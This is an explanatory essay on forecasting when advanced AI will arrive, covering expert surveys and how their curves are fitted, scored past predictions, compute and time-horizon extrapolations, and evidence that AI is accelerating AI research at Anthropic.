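The expected date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT launched. A survey from 2012 and 2013 used a much easier definition of HLMI and had a median date between 2040 and 2050. Researchers in 2023 expected the harder milestone at about that time.

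In September 2026, AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a report on a further survey from December 2024. Its full title ends with "sooner than we thought". By the end of that month, AI had met one of the survey's forecasts, about open problems in mathematics, almost three decades early.

### From three answers to one date

The dates in the table come from the gamma curves that the researchers fitted to each respondent's three answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three points. The researchers chose the parameters that made this sum as small as possible:

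(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁ is the probability the respondent gave for year t₁, F(t₁) is the curve's probability for the same year, and so on. The combined forecast is the average of all the respondents' curves.

The fitted curves can differ noticeably from the answers people gave. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found a respondent who gave 90% for a date 150 years away, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But the combined results hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that passed through all three points.

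Averaging the respondents' forecasts matters more. Suppose half the respondents are sure that HLMI will arrive in the 2030s, and the other half are sure it will arrive just after 2100. The average curve reaches 50% at the end of the 2030s and stays there until 2100. Any year in between could serve as the median, although no respondent expects HLMI to arrive in those years.

Expert opinions vary widely. When Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, the middle half of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The larger sample in 2023 gave a more precise average, but that did not mean researchers agreed.

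A few confident respondents can also pull up the mean. If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 10% and 5%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. Adamczewski preferred the median, mainly for convenience, and had very little confidence that it was an improvement. In these data, the median gives later dates than the mean for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones.

### How the question changes the answer

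A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. Experts should therefore give a date for occupations no later than their date for tasks, but in 2023 they gave one 69 years later.

The survey randomly assigned the two questions to different people, with 1,714 answering about tasks and 774 about occupations, so the respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. Because two random groups of that size should hold similar views on average, most of the gap must come from differences between the questions.

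The two questions differed in two ways besides the word "occupation". Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to give dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. After picturing a machine replacing a judge or a midwife, people may find full automation harder to imagine than if they had only read the phrase "every task".

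Another choice of wording had a large effect too. Half the respondents named the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski's summary of the raw answers gives these medians:

| Years after the survey | Asked to name the years | Asked to name the chances |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | – |
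| 10 | – | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | – | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | – |

The first group gave even odds within 20 years, and the second within 40. The fitted curves give 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

Adamczewski also suggests combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. News reports have tended to pick the more exciting number, and combining the two avoids that. But it treats two inconsistent answers as equally good measurements of one opinion, and many respondents may not have had a settled opinion.

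AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that changes between surveys are more informative than any single date, because the wording stays almost the same. The median answers also shifted towards earlier dates without any curve-fitting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the median answers for full automation of labour were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. In 2023 they were 40, 70 and 100 years.

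Grace and her co-authors also tried a less direct method in 2023. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If each area kept progressing at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for occupations, so it gives some support to the earlier date. But researchers may be no better at judging past progress in their field than at predicting when it will reach human level.

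### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions the same panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, whereas the surveys question many researchers once. In April and May 2026 it asked the panel about AGI, meaning a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do.

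The experts' median year of 2050 is easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by any year is therefore 0.8 times the conditional one:

| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the year is roughly halfway between 2050 and 2065, or about 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to two separate questions may come from different experts. Superforecasters also put the chance before 2100 at 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

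The panel's date of 2057 for AGI is surprisingly late next to the survey's 2047 for HLMI. HLMI should be harder to reach than the panel's AGI, because it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panel also answered more than two years after the survey, following a period of rapid progress. Who is asked and how the question is posed evidently affect the date as much as the milestone does. Central estimates from prediction markets are earlier than both, in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues.

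The panel's question also requires more than half of the panel to agree that AGI exists before it counts as having arrived. If a system met the definition in 2045 but most of the panel didn't agree that it had until 2049, the correct forecast would be 2049.

In the panel's early waves, the Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to questions worded like this. It asked forecasters what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, then reported the answers as the probabilities of those descriptions. Someone who is sure that 30 out of 100 panelists will call progress "rapid" answers 30%, but thinks there is almost no chance that a majority will. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report. The 2026 question asks for the probability that a majority will choose a description,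 so its answers are probabilities.

### Dates that came and went

AI's pioneers expected to succeed quickly. In 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's program, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 theorems from a famous logic textbook. Two years later, in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. A computer first proved a new theorem that mathematicians cared about, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996, and that was a minor result compared with those of 2026. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work people can do.

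Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s, in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found little difference between experts' predictions and other people's, or between recent predictions and those that had already failed.

A repeated prediction of "in about twenty years" is suspicious. If forecasters in 1970 and 2010 both had good evidence about the same event, the later group should expect a wait 40 years shorter. If both say twenty years, the predicted date has moved 40 years later, and the number may reflect how far ahead people like to predict, since twenty years is soon enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to check soon.

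Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* cites a 2012 study as showing that experts' predictions were no more accurate than the public's. If that study is Armstrong and Sotala's paper, the article overstates their result, because many of the predicted dates had not yet passed and nobody could judge the accuracy of those predictions.

The recent surveys do not fit the pattern of forecasts that keep putting the date about twenty years away. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, a drop of 21 years in a seven-year period. The respondents may be wrong about the date, but they were not just repeating "twenty years" out of habit.

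The most famous recent failure came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, with a deadline of 2021. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been talking only about interpreting images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even an accurate forecast about interpreting images would not have justified his advice to stop training radiologists, because they also talk to patients and other doctors, and a hospital needs regulators and insurers to agree before it can replace them.

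By September 2026, the ledger had graded five prominent forecasts and marked four of them wrong. One was Hinton's. The others were Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. All three men run AI companies. These forecasts are a poor sample, because the site picks the most prominent predictions, and bold predictions with early dates are more likely to become prominent. The site also marks a forecast wrong if it comes true a few months late.

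### Dates that AI beat

The one prediction in the ledger that came true was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. Most forecasters had expected it much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Their median dates were 2035 and 2030, respectively.

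Forecast dates for research mathematics were later. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent to the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. AI solved one 21 months after the survey. If a researcher gives an event an even chance of happening within 30 years, and assumes it is equally likely in each year that it hasn't already happened, it has about a 4% chance of happening in the first 21 months.

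The institute's panel did only slightly better in its first waves, in 2025. Its experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year until it happens. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines and sits on the panel, gave AI a 7% chance of a comparable result by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected such progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

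In October 2026 Todd scored a wider set of forecasts, including his own:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems with known answers | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | about 3 hours (most of the panel) | over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
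| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two tests were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The main exception was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. In the ledger, a promise that comes true a year late is a miss, but Todd treats it as a small error, so his view conflicts with the ledger less than it seems to.

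The third forecast in the table went out of date especially quickly. In the survey wave that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel's experts expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks by the end of the year, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could already manage 3.1-hour tasks. Todd had expected six hours by December, and in October that still looked about right.

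Some forecasts were accurate. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people, mostly in December 2024 and January 2025. The median forecast was mostly right on five tests related to AI research, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Many of these people worked in AI and expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and they were forecasting only a year ahead. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have much effect on economic output or employment. His forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may even turn out too high.

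### Bias or unpredictability?

Two forecasters can be equally wrong for different reasons. Suppose one of them is 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 years too late on five milestones. The other is 30 and 10 years too early on two, exactly right on one, and 15 and 25 years too late on the rest. For any set of errors:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance

The first term is bias and the second is scatter. The first forecaster has an average error of 10 years and a variance of 2, so the total is 10² + 2 = 102. Anyone who knows this can subtract 10 years from the next forecast and expect to be off by a year or two. The second forecaster has an average error of zero and a variance of 370, so no adjustment will help and the typical error remains about 19 years.

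Past AI forecasts have erred in both directions. Simon and Newell's date for computer chess was 29 years too early (it took 39 years instead of ten), and the 2024 survey's date for solving a Millennium problem in mathematics was 28 years too late (it took 21 months instead of 30 years). Adjusting a new forecast in proportion to an old error gives absurd results. In 2023, researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 24 years. Adjusted by the mathematics error, that forecast would have had HLMI arriving in early 2025. Adjusted by the chess error, it would put HLMI in about 2117.

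Recent errors are mostly in one direction, partly because of when people score the forecasts. Suppose researchers give each of 100 milestones an even chance of arriving within 30 years, and are exactly right about the odds. If each milestone that hasn't yet arrived has the same chance of arriving every year, about four or five will arrive within two years. Anyone who scores the forecasts then will find several that were decades too late and none that were too early, because no forecast date has passed yet. This objection applies to the 2054 forecast. It mostly doesn't apply to Todd's comparisons of test scores, because a score on a fixed date can be higher or lower than forecast.

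Even so, these misses provide few independent pieces of evidence. If AI progress sped up in 2024 for one reason, everyone who expected the old pace to continue would have underestimated gains in mathematics, programming and revenue together, so ten misses might reflect one mistake about the overall pace.

Todd names two mistakes that forecasters can correct. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also expected test scores to rise by a steady amount, when early in a test's life they tend to multiply by a steady factor. A rise from 2% to 4% therefore suggests a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he fixed both problems at the end of 2025. His 7% forecast for mathematics had another cause, which neither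 correction would have revealed. He thought that solving problems with known answers might be a long way from having new insights.

Repeated surprise in one direction is a sign of bias. Stephanie Chan, one of the 1,171 AI company employees who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), writes that the speed of progress has surprised her every few months, "no matter how often I update my predictions". A consistent forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later. If the coming year's news is equally likely to raise a 30% estimate to 50% or lower it to 10%, 30% is right. If the forecaster expects to raise the estimate to 50% whatever the news is, it should already be 50%.

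Chance can also produce a run of surprises in the same direction. If each direction is equally likely, five surprises in a row will all point the same way one time in 16. And forecasters who follow AI closely have moved their dates both earlier and later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says in its subtitle that rapid self-improvement will probably come in 2027 "after all".

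How much to adjust a forecast depends on its subject. Researchers' recent forecasts have been too late mainly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Forecasts with dates that were too early were often about jobs, where success also depends on employers, customers and the law. The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) doesn't require adoption, but it covers all physical work, including surgery and house wiring. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are good evidence that 2054 was a bad forecast for mathematics, but much weaker evidence about when a machine will be able to wire a house. Anyone who moves the HLMI date by as much as the mathematics date is assuming that both depend on the same progress.

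In 2022 Russell forecast, without giving a date, that researchers would turn away from end-to-end deep learning, a method in which one large neural network learns a whole task from examples. By December 2026 they mostly had not. The leading systems still have such a network at their centre, and developers improved them largely by training the network further and letting it reason for longer. Russell was partly right, because many of the best results also relied on separate components, such as written notes and the proof checker Lean.

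This counts against his view that known methods would soon run out, and so against his main reason for refusing to give a date. But it also shows how hard it is to predict research only a few years ahead, even for someone who had followed the field for decades.

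## Can trends and models supply a date?

Some researchers try to calculate a date instead of asking experts for one. Other people can then see which assumptions produce the date and change the ones they doubt, though a calculation isn't necessarily more accurate than an opinion.

### Brains, evolution and past research

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a system, so she looked for comparisons in biology. The lowest of her six "biological anchors" was the computation a brain performs in the first 30 years of life, which is about 10²⁴ operations if it performs about 10¹⁵ a second. The highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which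 may have been about 10⁴¹ operations. Most of the other four were estimates for training an artificial neural network roughly as powerful as a brain.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then projected when a developer could afford the required computation as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms needed fewer operations to get the same results. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later.

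Cotra's worst error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on her method, which found that she had been close on spending and chip prices but that algorithms had improved by 200% a year, not the 30% she assumed. She had based that assumption mainly on one study of a single image-recognition task. Over ten years, improvement of 30% a year cuts the computation needed for the same result to about a fourteenth, while 200% a year cuts it to less than a fifty-thousandth.

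The anchors are a deeper weakness. A machine may need far more or far less computation than a brain to learn the same thing. The highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, so the date depends heavily on the weight given to each anchor. The method also assumes that steady improvements to known algorithms will be enough, which Russell doubts.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, took the opposite approach in 2021 and ignored almost everything people knew about AI. His "semi-informative priors" treat each year of research since 1956 as an attempt that failed. In the simplest version:

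chance of success in the next year = 1 / (m + n)

Here n is the number of failed years so far, and 1/m is the chance of success that a forecaster would have given the first year. Davidson compared AI with other ambitious research goals and chose about 1/300 for 1/m. After 65 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the chance for 2021 is 1/365. The chances for 2021 to 2036 add up to about 4%. Davidson also tried counting researchers' work and computing power instead of years, so that busy years count as more attempts. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

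The choice of m is partly guesswork. In the simplest version, setting m to 100 gives about a 9% chance by 2036, and setting it to 1,000 gives 1.5%. The method also uses only success or failure as evidence. It would count 2021 to 2026 as six more failures and lower the yearly chance slightly, although AI improved enormously in those years. It is a reasonable starting point when there is no other evidence, but forecasters now have a lot of it.

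### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

More recent forecasts start from what AI systems can already do. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the original method. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long skilled people took to complete them. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve to each model's results. The curve has this form:

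P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

P(t) is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and b measures how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which P(t) is 0.5. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h.

METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, or doubling every 3.6 months.

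In May 2026 the best 80% horizon that METR had measured was 3.1 hours. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so the number of doublings needed to reach a year-long task is:

log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

At four months per doubling, that takes about 37 months and gives mid-2029. At seven months per doubling, it takes about 65 months and gives late 2031.

Even short extrapolations of this kind have gone wrong. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from five. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

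### Threshold, tasks and shape

Nobody knows what time horizon general-purpose AI would need, and the date also depends on the success rate required. If b is 1, a model with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours has a 99% horizon of about 7.5 minutes. At four months per doubling, raising the 99% horizon to 2,000 hours would take 14 doublings, or 56 months, compared with 37 months for the 80% horizon.

The horizon also depends on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which take about 17 months at the faster rate. Two forecasters could therefore use the same trend and disagree by well over a year because they had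 different tasks in mind.

In November 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. One new task was to design tests of AI for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in coding tasks is weak evidence of when such gaps will close.

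The shape of the curve is also disputed. Growth could speed up if month-long and year-long projects require mostly the same skills, because the later doublings would then be easier. It could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, on which developers had been spending little. They could multiply that spending quickly at first, but once it takes up much of their budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget.

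Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in the length of tasks AI can complete came from passing through this easier range, and that gain can't be repeated.

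Errors in the horizon matter less to the date than errors in its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would shift the date by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which could also distort the doubling time.

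### When AI speeds up AI research

All these extrapolations could be wrong if AI changes the pace of its own development. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings of some measure of ability, and the first takes 12 months. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, the total is:

12 × (1 + r + r² + … + r⁹) months

| Each doubling takes | r | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 0.8 | 4.5 years |
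| the same time | 1 | 10 years |
| 20% more time than the last | 1.2 | 26 years |

Better AI makes research faster, which lowers r. But the easiest improvements come first, so each doubling takes more research than the last, which raises r. If a doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast and the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much research, r is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8. If the next doubling takes 1.8 times as much, r is 1.2. Nobody can measure the speedup or the increase in research needed precisely, and the difference between an r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2 alone moves the date by more than 20 years.

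With r at 0.8, the formula would fit an unlimited number of doublings into five years, which is physically impossible. Something would eventually have to slow progress, such as the time needed to run experiments or build chip factories. Forecasters disagree about whether that would happen before or after AI had far surpassed people.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on research feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

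Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains the published part of the evidence. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, its models' scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

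METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the current acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. At Anthropic, one researcher said AI let the staff try many ideas that had previously taken too long to implement, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

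Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to reach its own conclusions and to say where redactions mattered, so the report is much better evidence than a company's own claim. But it is still mostly one team's judgement about one company, and it concerns tasks with clear answers.

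### Twice the progress from ten times the work

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this could be consistent with a doubling of progress.

AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while training computation still contributes one, better algorithms must contribute three, triple what they did before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

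Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product:

progress ∝ √(work × computation)

Under the square-root formula, with the same computation for experiments, tripling progress takes nine times as much work and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. The formula is only a convenient assumption, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that a reported speed-up of 12 times is less absurd than it sounds. It also shows why forecasters should not treat speed-ups in employees' work as speed-ups in AI progress.

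Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding. Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, is more cautious. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI does more research work, more work amounts to more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the report is strong evidence about the first stage, because AI added more work than he had expected. He thinks it is only weak evidence about the second, because a shortage of computation for experiments could still limit the effect of extra work once progress is several times faster than today. He concludes that continued acceleration has become more likely but "could still go either way".

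The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the faster progress may instead reflect a single speedup at each company, not repeated speedups across the industry. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, possibly because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

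This explanation fits the public scores well, but METR saw evidence about the cause that nostalgebraist did not. If a single change in training sped up Anthropic's progress, its models should keep improving at roughly the new pace. If AI is driving the acceleration instead, the pace should keep rising unless the research gets harder just as quickly.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has combined these kinds of evidence and published each change of mind. Its dates are easy to misread because they refer to four different milestones:

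- an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster
- an Automated Coder, which an AI company would find harder to give up than all its human software engineers
- a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks

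| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median: 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029; Lifland's: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028; Lifland's: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: November 2027; Lifland's: January 2030 |
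| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | The authors' range: 35–65% before 2028 |

The first forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which the intelligence explosion happens in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, but the group kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely year. Other members had later medians, and one suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

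By April 2026 the group was using METR's time horizons to forecast an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates earlier mainly because the horizon was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. He made that change by judgement rather than measurement, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

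In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to two other methods because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months:

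log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028, but current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4 on average. With the same doubling time, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 to about September 2027.

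More objective measures have their own problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code vary in usefulness.

Kokotajlo was struck that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him almost the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the main inputs to all three methods himself. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that its authors may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. The medians also hide large disagreements. Kokotajlo's 10% to 90% range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October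 2070.

METR's report on Anthropic led to the November forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%, even in their fastest model. They kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

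The November dates are for harder milestones than an Automated Coder, so the table understates the change. Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than anyone else in the group, had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The group then moved its forecasts mainly because of one report whose evidence is mostly secret. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, the group will have to reverse much of that change. The model's new dates also deserve less trust because it did not predict the report, and the group could not yet explain what had gone wrong.

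Others accept the evidence but not the dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that a small change in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

Six weeks before METR's report, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam argued against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He expects very rapid progress but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

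In such a weak loop, AI would help to improve itself, but the effect would die out. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to another a fifth as large. An initial gain of 10 points would then add 2 more, then 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. The loop would sustain itself only if each gain led to another at least as large.

Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains in test scores bring much smaller practical gains, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Developers may therefore need better AI just to keep progress from slowing, so AI could do most of the research without making progress any faster.

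Naam also argued in September that progress was not accelerating. METR's report is evidence against that, at least at Anthropic. It does not refute his main argument, because a company can double its pace without starting a process that sustains itself. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This supports Russell's view that new ideas are needed, but respondents were judging current approaches, not predicting whether or when AGI would arrive. The survey also came before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. It is unclear whether "current approaches" covers reinforcement learning on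 reasoning, which was already in use but which developers have since expanded greatly.

Scaling has physical and financial limits too. In 2024 Epoch AI examined electricity, chip production, data and the delays in moving data between chips. It concluded that by 2030 developers could probably train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as was used to train GPT-4. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. In another study, Epoch expected developers to have used nearly all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032, although models can also learn from images, text written by other models and trial and error.

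Money may run out first. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost rises 2.5-fold a year, it will cost about $600 billion after seven years, or roughly 2% of what the United States produces in a year. Spending could keep growing that fast only if AI earned enough to pay for it. Otherwise, growth in computation would slow to a rate closer to that of the economy.

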